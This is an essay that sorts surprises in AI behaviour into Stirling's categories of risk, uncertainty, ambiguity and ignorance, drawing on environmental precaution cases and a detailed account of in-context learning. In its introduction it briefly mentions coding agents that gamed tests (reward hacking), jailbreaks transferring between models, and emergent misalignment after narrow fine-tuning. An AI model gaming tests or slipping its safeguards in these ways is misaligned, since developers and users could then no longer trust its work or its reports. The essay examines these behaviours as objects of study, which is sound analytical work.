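# Were the surprises in AI behavior foreseeable? Sorting them into uncertainty and ignorance

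## Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Precautionary governance allows public authorities to act against a possible harm from a hazardous technology before scientists have settled how likely that harm is. German environmental policy gave this approach legal form in the 1980s. Its most widely accepted wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. "Lack of certainty" covers several different conditions. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn next year but knows a lot about how often houses burn. A regulator who approves a chemical without suspecting that it can cause a particular illness is in a much worse position, because estimating probabilities more carefully will not reveal an outcome that nobody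 has considered.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have also been surprised by how their systems behave. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, turned out to learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Inputs that defeated one model's safeguards also defeated those of other models (jailbreak transfer). Coding agents passed developers' tests without doing the intended work (reward hacking). Models given further training on one narrow, flawed task went on to behave harmfully across many unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). Whether anyone could have foreseen these behaviors depends on what kind of gap in knowledge preceded each one. The terms for distinguishing these kinds go back to an economist's 1921 book.

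### Knight on measurable and unmeasurable chances

Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits when perfect competition should push prices down to costs. A common answer was that profit rewards firms for bearing risk. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) objected that much of what people call risk cannot produce profit, because a firm can budget for it. In his example, a champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost, like glass or labor, and customers pay for it. Fire insurance also turns a possible loss into a fixed cost for building owners, by pooling many buildings.

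The cases differ in how the probability can be found. Anyone can calculate the chance of a fair die landing on six without throwing it. The chance of a fire can't be calculated that way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting past fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other to belong to a group of cases worth counting. The manufacturer can still form an estimate, and even a view of how far to trust it, but has no body of experience to check either against. Knight used "risk" for the die and the fire and reserved "uncertainty" for the factory, arguing that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

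Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than later summaries tend to make it, and he knew this. He conceded that nothing is wholly unique, so anyone who loosens the standard of similarity far enough can always assemble a group of cases, and he saw every gradation between the insurer's tables and the one-off judgment. He also allowed that a person facing a single decision behaves the same way in both conditions, expressing his confidence as odds and acting on them. Statisticians in the Bayesian tradition later went much further, arguing that anybody willing to bet on an event thereby has a probability for it. That seems right, but such a probability is only as good as the judgment behind it, and a public agency that imposes burdens on other people usually needs stronger support than that.

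The insurer knows that the house may burn, and the manufacturer knows that the extension may lose money. Knight had little to say about outcomes that no one had thought of. "For completeness", he added to his list events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, gave that leftover factor its own category. In *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, written for the Canadian body responsible for nuclear waste, Stirling (2003) separates an assessor's knowledge of possibilities (what could happen) from knowledge of their likelihoods. Each kind of knowledge can be secure or shaky, which gives a matrix of four conditions. Stirling calls all four together "incertitude", because "uncertainty" already names one of them.

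| | Secure knowledge of what could happen | Shaky knowledge of what could happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure knowledge of how likely it is** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Shaky knowledge of how likely it is** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

A town on a river with a long record of floods faces risk in the strict sense. Its engineers can list the possible water levels, work out from the record how often each occurs, and weigh the cost of a higher wall against the damage it would prevent. Conventional risk assessment works well in this case, and the town can use it to rank its options.

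If the climate changes, the engineers can still list the possible water levels, but the old record no longer gives trustworthy frequencies and they have no model good enough to replace it. They have moved from risk into uncertainty. (Stirling gives routine floods as an example of risk and floods under climate change as an example of uncertainty, so the same hazard can fall under either heading.) The best tools left are scenarios and sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an assumption and sees how much the conclusion changes. The town can describe its options but has no sound way to rank them.

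Ambiguity arises when people disagree over what counts as harm and how much each harm should weigh. Suppose a council plans a bypass, and everybody agrees on how much traffic will leave the high street. A shopkeeper sees lost trade, a parent sees a safer walk to school, and a birdwatcher cares only about the marsh under the new road. Better traffic data will not settle their disagreement. As evidence that experts have the same problem, Stirling cites 63 large risk assessments of eight ways of generating electricity, all of which expressed the damage in money per unit of power. Results for a single technology differed by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that the ranking of the eight depended on which study one chose. Some of that spread presumably reflects real differences between power plants and places, but Stirling attributes it mainly to analysts' assumptions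 about which harms to count and how to price them.

Under ignorance, in Stirling's terms, the assessor has neither a basis for probabilities nor a complete list of outcomes, and admitting this means admitting that surprise is possible. Suppose a surveyor carefully checks a house for damp, subsidence and flooding, and years later the buyers fall ill from a vapor given off by the wall insulation. At the time of the sale, nobody had thought of insulation as a cause of illness. The surveyor did not misjudge a probability, because the hazard was not on the list of things to check. Stirling gives the link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human brain disease as an example of ignorance.

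Ignorance is awkward to argue about. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) reproduces an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001 that shows why. A member of a British government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing genetically modified organisms whether people were reasonable to worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair answered, "Which unknowns?", and when pressed said that scientists have to be specific. That is a fair reply to a worry about uncertainty, but no one can specify an unknown unknown. Still, the chair had a point, because an objection that names no danger applies equally to every new technology and so doesn't help in choosing among them.

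Forecasters have the same problem. They can give at least a rough probability for a named event, but no one can ask them for the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. A careful forecaster may sensibly reserve a few percent for "something else", but that does not help a laboratory decide what to test for.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, published a related scheme in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), a decade before Stirling's paper. It includes a condition he calls indeterminacy, in which experts forget that their knowledge holds only under limited conditions and extend it to a more complex world that they cannot control. Stirling treats parts of indeterminacy as ambiguity.

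Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, calls the matrix a heuristic, not a taxonomy, and expects the four conditions to occur together in practice. His main complaint is about regulators who treat all of them as risk because risk is the only one they can calculate. Cases also move between conditions over time. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies the four conditions to epidemics, describes outbreaks that officials present as manageable risk at one moment and that leave them in ignorance, sometimes unadmitted, at another. The condition therefore depends on whose knowledge is being considered and at what date, so calling a hazard "unforeseeable" is incomplete without specifying both.

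### Why the European volume put ignorance first

These terms reached a wider public through *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001. The cases run from 1896 to 2000 and include asbestos, collapsing fisheries and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Stirling and Wynne were among the editors, so the closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, develops their work and is not an independent check on it.

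The chapter defines risk, uncertainty and ignorance in a box. Under risk, assessors know all the possible outcomes in advance and can adequately express their relative likelihood as probabilities. Under uncertainty, they lack an adequate basis in data or theory for assigning probabilities, because the activity may be new or its setting may be complex or variable. Under ignorance, some of the possibilities are unknown, and decision-makers face "the continual prospect of surprise". The box does not define ambiguity, but the editors stress that judgments about what is at risk are full of subjective assumptions and values.

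The first of the twelve lessons that follow is to acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as uncertainty and risk. The editors base this lesson on the case histories. Somebody had assessed the risks of every activity in the volume, formally or informally, but the assessors neglected the near certainty that some factors lay outside the assessment. The editors call this the source of "inevitable surprises" and consider responding to it central to being precautionary. It also makes sense to put this lesson first because several of the later ones are ways of living with ignorance. Long-term monitoring catches effects that nobody predicted, and a diverse set of technologies keeps one bad surprise from being ruinous.

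The editors' answer to how anyone can prepare for an unknown outcome is the best available reply to the chair in London. Officials who don't know what a substance will do may still know properties of it that affect how bad a surprise would be. If an artificial chemical persists for decades and spreads everywhere, any problem it causes will take many years to go away. A regulator can know that on the first day and screen for persistence and spread. The drawback is that screening will hold back some persistent chemicals that would have proved harmless, and it gives little guidance on which harm to look for.

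The European Environment Agency chapter also distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody knows, from institutional ignorance, where someone in society has the relevant information but it is not available to the people making the decision. Most of the case studies contain an example of institutional ignorance. Better communication helps with institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance calls for research and for technological choices that people can adapt or reverse. Research can turn ignorance into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk, but it can also uncover new things that nobody understands. For example, when Canadian modelers added more biological data to a model of how fish species interact, the species became harder to predict.

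### How developers make a language model

Applying these terms to AI requires a rough idea of where a language model's behavior comes from. The model takes in text and computes, for every possible next word or word fragment, the probability that it comes next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run an enormous collection of text through the model while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of 1 in 4 and falls to about 0.69 for 1 in 2.

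A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as well-written replies to requests. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers or finished work, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring output more frequent.

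The average error is surprisingly easy to forecast. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of smaller models and extend to larger ones. A common form is

L(N) = L₀ + a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of weights, L₀ is the error that no increase in size removes, and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate. With b at 0.1, a model ten times larger has about a fifth less of the removable error. Similar curves hold for the amount of text and of computation, so a developer can estimate the loss of a model before paying to train it.

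But the loss is an average over every kind of text. Words that depend on adding two large numbers correctly make up a tiny share of that text, so getting them right or wrong hardly changes the average. Developers also can't find the ability by reading the program, because programmers write code for the model's structure and training procedure, not instructions for arithmetic or translating French. If the model can do these things, the ability lies in the weights, which researchers can so far read only in part. Developers therefore find out what a model can do by giving it tasks, and some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Testing has the same limit as the house survey, because someone has to think of a task before setting it.

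A scaling law therefore puts developers in something close to risk with respect to average error, but leaves them in uncertainty or ignorance about particular behaviors. Which of these applied to each of the four surprises depends on whether anyone had described the behavior beforehand and given a reason to expect it. If someone had, the condition was uncertainty, because the unknown was the onset, meaning the model size, training stage or date at which the behavior would first appear. The developers may still have been surprised through institutional ignorance, because they had not come across the description or had not taken it seriously. If nobody had described the behavior, the condition was ignorance in the full sense.

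## How to tell an unforeseen category from an unknown onset

An earlier description of a behavior does not by itself show that the category was foreseen. The description may have been so vague that it would fit anything. The writer may have given no reason to expect the behavior, or a reason that applied to a different kind of system. The developers may also never have read it. An assessor can deal with these possibilities in five steps.

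1. Describe the behavior, and state how broad the description is.
2. Search for descriptions of that kind of behavior from before anyone saw it in the systems in question.
3. Check whether the earlier writers gave a mechanism, meaning an account of what would produce the behavior, and whether it covers those systems.
4. Check whether they gave a time, a size or a probability, and on what basis.
5. Find out whether the developers knew of the descriptions, and how they responded.

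Asking for a mechanism excludes lucky guesses. A novelist who imagines a machine that lies to its owner describes a kind of behavior but gives engineers no reason to expect it from the machine they are building.

| What the assessor finds | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier description, or none with a mechanism that covers the system | Unforeseen by anyone | Societal ignorance |
| A description with such a mechanism, which the developers had not come across | Foreseen elsewhere but unknown to the developers | Institutional ignorance |
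| A description with such a mechanism, which the developers knew and set aside | Foreseen but dismissed | Uncertainty that the developers took for a negligible risk |
| A description with such a mechanism, which the developers took seriously, but no sound date or probability | Foreseen with unknown onset | Uncertainty |

If the earlier writers also had a sound basis for a date or a probability, the developers faced risk in the strict sense and had little excuse for surprise. An unknown onset often helps explain why people dismiss a warning, since it is easy to put off dealing with a danger that has no date. The classification of an event can also differ by group and date.

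"Unforeseen by anyone" is the least secure of the four verdicts. A single old paper can overturn it, and no search can cover everything people have written, let alone what they said to colleagues.

### CFCs, DES and asbestos

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing. General Motors chemists developed them as refrigerants in the 1930s because older refrigerants could burn, explode or poison people, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans. CFCs are hazardous because they destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

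Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, recounts that in the years just before 1974, scientists worried about the effects on ozone of water vapor and nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft, and of chlorine compounds in the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. They did not connect any of this with CFCs. The British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air all the way to Antarctica, but he was using them to trace how air moves between the hemispheres. The mechanisms people had in mind did not cover CFCs, so the verdict for that period is "unforeseen by anyone".

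It was a close thing, though. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, published the missing mechanism after about four months' work, using data that other people had already published. CFCs last for decades because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) and then with single oxygen atoms (O):

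Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Ozone loss from CFCs was a foreseen category from 1974, when Molina and Rowland described a mechanism. They also estimated its size and timing, but other scientists kept revising the numbers. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), the pair predicted a loss of 7 to 13 percent over a hundred years, and by 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that total ozone might increase by 1 percent. When estimates differ even on whether a quantity will rise or fall, it is uncertain. American regulators nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, a decade before measurements confirmed a worldwide loss. For them, the hazard was foreseen with unknown onset. The industries that made and used CFCs set up a committee that disputed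 every part of the mechanism, so for them the hazard was "foreseen but dismissed".

A harm can be preventable even if nobody foresaw it. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic estrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Years later some of the daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, which the European Environment Agency volume calls "a complete surprise". But trials in 1953 had already shown that DES did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of mothers and was harmful to them. Few people appreciated this at the time, companies kept marketing the drug, and regulators did not ban it for another 20 to 30 years. If doctors had looked harder at whether DES worked, they would have spared some of the daughters without knowing anything about the cancer.

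Asbestos is the clearest case of dismissal. Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs, and reported that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe how officials ignored her and the women inspectors who repeated the warning, without refuting them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor added that factories were reportedly taking more care with dust, so the disease had become less likely. The inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked the story of the nine deaths. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to insure asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931,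 after a study of 363 workers found lung scarring in a quarter of them, and in two thirds of those with 20 or more years in the job.

### How broad the description should be

*More or less precaution?*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, has a table that lists asbestos as a known risk from 1930 but gives mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that asbestos causes, as an example of ignorance before 1959. Both entries are defensible, because by 1959 there had long been warnings that asbestos dust damages the lungs, but not that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

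Anyone who wants a particular verdict on whether a behavior was foreseen can get it by describing the behavior broadly or narrowly enough. Every failure of a language model was foreseen if "the model may misbehave" counts as predicting it, and none was if the prediction had to include the exact transcript of the conversation, which no one has ever predicted.

A workable rule is to describe the behavior just specifically enough that somebody could have designed a safeguard or a measurement for it. "The model may misbehave" is too broad to design a test around. "The model may repeat private details from its training text" is about right, because a developer can plant invented details in the text and check whether the model repeats them. Predicting the exact wording of the reply is too narrow, since knowing it would not change the test.

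The rule separates mesothelioma from the older warnings about asbestos. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases, all but two in people with earlier exposure, some of whom had merely played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer took about 40 years to appear. The British rules of 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process. Protecting neighbors, children and short-term workers required different measures, so mesothelioma counts as a category of its own. (Its date is still arguable, because doctors had seen the cancer in people exposed to asbestos in the 1940s.)

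The rule gives a different result for the link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease, which Stirling used as an example of ignorance. British veterinary officials thought it acceptably unlikely that the cattle disease would pass to people. But according to the European Environment Agency volume, people in the United States had regarded a similar link between scrapie, a disease of sheep, and the human illness as possible since the 1970s, and the authorities there had banned infected animals from the food chain. Keeping sick animals out of food protects people against both diseases, so the rule puts them in the same category, which somebody had foreseen. For the British officials, the verdict is therefore closer to "foreseen but dismissed" than to ignorance.

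A category can be specific enough for choosing a safeguard but too broad for choosing what to measure. Molina and Rowland predicted a gradual thinning of ozone around the world. In 1985 British scientists reported a much more abrupt loss of up to half the ozone over Antarctica each spring. This ozone hole depends on reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, and Molina and Rowland had knowingly left reactions with particles out of their model because too little was known about them. A ban on CFCs addresses both the thinning and the hole, so the hole was foreseen for the purpose of prevention. But nobody had been given a reason to look for it over Antarctica in spring, so it was unforeseen for the purpose of detection. In such cases an assessor should give both verdicts and say which purpose each one serves.

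The safeguard also has to be one that somebody would design specifically for this behavior. Screening chemicals for persistence would have caught CFCs even if nobody had thought of ozone, so a regulator who screened for persistence could not claim to have foreseen the damage.

### Hindsight

It is much easier to think of the right safeguard once you know what went wrong. Hindsight bias leads people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was, and how likely they themselves would have thought it. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of British factories, wrote in 1934 that, "looking back in the light of present knowledge", he felt that people had badly missed their chances to discover and prevent asbestos disease. Only two years earlier, a freelance investigator had drawn attention to cancer in three people with asbestos-scarred lungs, and Legge, by then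 an adviser to the trade unions, had suggested that they could get rid of the man by paying him a small fee.

The same bias affects how an assessor reads old documents. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* reports that in 1984 a Japanese scientist told a conference he had measured extremely low ozone at an Antarctic station in the spring of 1982. Readers today see the discovery of the ozone hole in his account, but his colleagues recognized its full significance only after the British paper of 1985. NASA's satellite had also been recording unusually low values for years, and its operators seem to have taken them for measurement errors.

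Searching for early warnings after the event is also biased, because the searcher already knows the right keywords and will find the one speculation that came true among many that did not. Around 1970, scientists warned that water vapor from supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. The effect turned out to be very small, and the warning rarely appears in accounts of foresight. Schummer similarly notes that Molina and Rowland's idea now looks so obvious that people wonder why nobody had it sooner, and he warns that this can mislead moral judgments about everyone who missed it.

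Predictions made before the result are better evidence because they are dated, the forecaster could not have known the answer, and the mistakes stay on record along with the successes. Molina and Rowland's first model predicted a faster and longer-lasting loss of ozone than scientists eventually measured, partly because some of the published reaction rates it used were inaccurate. Readers can see both that error and that the core of the model survived. An old paper found afterwards shows that an idea was available, but not how many specialists believed it or would have bet on it.

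A survey can ask many specialists what they expect before they see a result, as one research team did before it published its findings on emergent misalignment. But a question that names the behavior suggests the category to respondents who might never have thought of it, so the answers show how plausible experts find an outcome once the question raises it. To learn whether they would have thought of it themselves, the surveyor has to ask an open question, such as what could go wrong, and record the answers.

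### Black swans and imaginable surprises

Climate researchers have made lists of this kind. At a 1994 summer workshop in Aspen, about two dozen scholars listed many possible surprises in global environmental change, along with their potential to push carbon dioxide emissions unexpectedly high or low. Schneider, Turner and Garriga (1998), in *Imaginable surprise in global change science*, used the exercise to develop their concept of an "imaginable surprise", an event that departs from the expectations of "some definable community". They reasoned that some observers often anticipate an event that most people do not. The term therefore does not distinguish a category that was foreseen elsewhere from one that the community had heard of and dismissed.

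Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, draws that line. He works with the term "black swan", which the writer Nassim Taleb popularized for rare, extreme events that take people by surprise. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three types:

- unknown unknowns, which nobody has thought of;
- "unknown knowns", which others know about and the people assessing the risk do not;
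- events that the assessors know about but consider so improbable that they do not believe they will happen.

These three types correspond closely to "unforeseen by anyone", "foreseen elsewhere but unknown to the developers" and "foreseen but dismissed". The 2011 tsunami that flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant belongs to the last type, because analysts had considered such a wave too unlikely to plan for.

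Haugen and Vinnem (2015) object that Aven's definition of "black swan" is too broad, and would keep the term for unknown unknowns only. They have a point, because people usually take "black swan" to mean that nobody could have known, so a company can use the term to excuse ignoring a warning. But Aven's types are still useful if people state which one they mean.

Aven's scheme has no obvious place for a behavior that everyone expected but that arrived sooner, or on a larger scale, than they had prepared for. Parker and Risbey cover that case in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*. They describe a climate modeler who knows that several of the numbers in the model are uncertain, but tests only what happens when the starting conditions change. The real warming may then fall outside the range of results, although the modeler could have anticipated it by varying the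 other numbers too. Parker and Risbey distinguish this from a "genuine surprise", where the researcher had not recognized a factor as even potentially relevant, so filling every known gap would not have helped. When developers knew that a behavior would come but were unprepared for its onset, they may have made the modeler's mistake of not testing uncertainties they knew about.

### Disputes that more evidence will not settle

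People can agree on every date and document and still disagree about whether a warning was dismissed. The European Environment Agency editors write that publication of the ozone mechanism in a leading journal "did not prevent regulatory neglect" until there was firm evidence of actual effects. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, present the same history as "an Immediate Global Response".

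Some of this disagreement goes away once each side says which countries it means. The United States, Canada and three Nordic countries moved against CFC spray cans within a few years of the warning, while Japan and several western European countries, which had recently built CFC plants, resisted strong measures well into the 1980s. The two sides still disagree about how fast is fast enough. Thirteen years passed between the 1974 paper and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that committed countries to phasing out CFCs. That is quick for an international treaty but slow given the CFCs released in the meantime. No new document from the archives would settle this dispute, which Stirling would call ambiguity, because the two sides value the delay differently.

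The date of the first warning is ambiguous in a similar way. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* puts it at 1974 but concedes that some may argue that important clues were missed earlier. Everybody accepts that the reaction rates and Lovelock's measurements were already in print. Whether they amounted to a clue before anyone put them together depends on what one expects of the people who had access to them.

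Asbestos has produced much less of this kind of argument. According to *Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 regulations, scholars broadly agree that Britain regulated asbestos long after people understood the hazard, and that manufacturers, medical scientists and factory inspectors all deserve blame. When a dispute over the verdict does arise, it helps to ask each side what document would change its mind. If either can name one, the search is unfinished. Otherwise they are arguing about definitions or values, and the honest course is to publish each verdict with the description and the standard behind it. Courts can't do this when they decide whether a harm was foreseeable, because they must apply a single standard.

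## In-context learning

Suppose someone types these three lines into a language model that has had only pretraining:

```
l.e!m/o n = lemon
r/i.v!e r = river
c!a/n.d l/e =
```

A large model will usually continue with "candle". The prompt contains no instruction, and nobody has fine-tuned the model to clean up words. Its weights do not change either, so the next user gets the same model. The two finished lines make "candle" the most probable continuation of the third. This is in-context learning. Researchers name their tests of it after the number of examples in the prompt. Zero-shot tests give only an instruction, one-shot tests give a single example, and few-shot tests give several, typically 10 to 100.

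The usual alternative in 2019 was fine-tuning, which needed thousands of examples for each new task. In-context learning saves that work, but it also lets anyone who can write a few examples give a model a task its developers never tested.

### What OpenAI found and expected

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained only to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.) gave two reasons to expect more from it. The first was that web pages contain demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French remark and then gives the English. Predicting the English well amounts to translating, so Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks that text demonstrates. The second was that when a task is written out as text, the right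 answer is just the next stretch of text, so a perfect predictor of text would also perform the task perfectly. This argument leaves open how close to perfect a real model must be before it can perform the tasks.

To test translation, Radford and colleagues filled the prompt with pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence" and left the last pair unfinished. Translating from French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's score still surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data and found only about 10 megabytes of French in its 40 gigabytes of text. On factual questions, with example questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-2 got 4.1 percent right, and the smallest version no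 more than 1 percent. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called such results surprising but forecast that performance would rise with more computation and data.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested that forecast in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Average error had fallen smoothly as models grew, and they thought it "plausible" that in-context learning would improve as strongly. To check, they trained models of eight sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them on trivia questions, two-digit addition, and removing stray symbols from a word, which is the task in the prompt above.

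| Task | Examples in the prompt | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| Trivia questions | 1 | 4.2 | 26.5 | 51.3 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions | 64 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 99.6 |
| Two-digit addition | 50 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
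| Removing symbols | 1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 45.4 |
| Removing symbols | 100 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |

Trivia scores rise steadily with model size, so a developer with the three smaller models could have made a fair guess at the fourth's score. But on addition, a developer with only the two smallest models would have seen scores below 5 percent and had little reason to expect 100.

The examples also seem to serve different purposes in different tasks. In the largest model, 64 examples raise the trivia score by only 7 points, presumably because the facts are already in the weights and the examples mostly show what form the answer should take. On symbol removal, the same model got 8.3 percent with an instruction alone and 67.2 percent with 100 examples. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that the model really does learn such tasks from the prompt, since text on the web is unlikely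 to contain them. But more examples do not always help. The 13-billion-parameter model was better at addition with one example than with 50.

A year later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), by a large group at Stanford, described in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Nobody had trained GPT-3 for it, but OpenAI had written in 2019 that it expected the ability to arise and built GPT-3 partly to test that expectation, so at least some people had anticipated it.

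### Networks trained to learn from examples

Brown and colleagues described the ability as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, and cited a 2001 paper by Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell. The three trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Each training sequence came from a different mathematical function, and at each step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one. Because the function changed with each sequence, training could lower the error only by finding weights that let the network identify the current function from earlier examples. After the researchers froze the weights, the network could still learn a new function from examples in its input.

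In 2016 Adam Santoro and colleagues did something similar with memory-augmented networks, which have a separate store they can read from and write to. They trained one to label handwritten characters and reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so the network had to learn which label went with which character from the examples it had just received.

In all this work, the designers trained the network on a family of tasks they had chosen, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on ordinary text, with no chosen family of tasks. The earlier work made in-context learning in language models foreseeable only if ordinary text can serve the same purpose as a chosen family of tasks, and the strongest reason to think it can comes from Bayesian statistics.

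### The Bayesian account

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, reviewed meta-learning at the AI company DeepMind and explained why it works. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 90 percent of the time, and both are equally likely. Before any toss, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 70 percent. After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin is weighted has risen to about 85 percent, and the best estimate for the next toss is 84 percent. In general, for a sequence from an unknown source θ,

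P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

where the sum runs over all the possible sources. Each source makes its own prediction, and the formula weights that prediction by how well the source fits the sequence so far.

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict tosses from many such coins, picked at random. The usual training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those in the formula. Training therefore pushes the network toward Bayesian updating, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule. The updating happens in the network's internal activity while it processes the sequence, and the weights stay fixed.

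Ortega and colleagues also argued that this can happen without a designer. They considered a predictor that receives one endless stream of data but has only finitely many internal states, so it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each return works like the start of a new sequence, because the predictor has kept nothing that distinguishes this return from the last. But the source of the data may be in a different condition each time, and that hidden condition acts as θ. One long stream therefore supplies many tasks. They called the result "spontaneous meta-learning" and warned that developers cannot easily control what such a system will learn to learn, which could produce undesirable properties. Their review appeared in May 2019, three months after GPT-2 and a year before GPT-3.

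The same argument applies to language models. Each web page is a new sequence from a hidden source with its own language, subject and layout, and a good predictor has to infer these from the first few lines. A prompt made of "scrambled word = word" pairs is evidence about what kind of text will follow.

The main weakness is that the proof assumes a predictor that has reached the lowest possible loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Work from 2025 supports the account where the assumption roughly holds and limits it elsewhere. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the result, again for a network that is expressive enough and fully trained, and cites experiments in which deliberately meta-trained networks reached the Bayesian optimum. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found that performance varied with the index numbers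 that a model's vocabulary assigns to word fragments. A predictor that had learned the abstract rule would perform the same whichever fragments appeared in the examples. The paper concludes that in-context learning still depends on the statistics of the training text, and conjectures that this limits what a model can learn from a prompt alone.

### Induction heads

The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor outputs but not how a network computes it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. At each word, an attention head gives weights to the earlier words and copies information from those with the highest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of heads that together complete repeated patterns. If a story mentions "Inspector Quill" and the word "Inspector" comes up again a page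 later, the pair can predict "Quill".

1. The first head copies into each position some information about the word just before it. The position of "Quill" now also carries the information that "Inspector" preceded it.
2. At the second "Inspector", a head in a later layer gives most weight to positions whose preceding word was "Inspector", which leads it to "Quill". This second head is the induction head.
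3. The induction head raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

The procedure works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is more than a table of memorized phrases. It needs at least two layers, so single-layer models do not develop it. The researchers proposed that larger models use a looser version that matches similar items as well as identical ones, and that this version accounts for most in-context learning.

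"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th word fragment of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement came in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The change was abrupt enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. Changing a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time also shifted the improvement, and disabling the heads in small models sharply reduced in-context learning. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for large models is only correlational.

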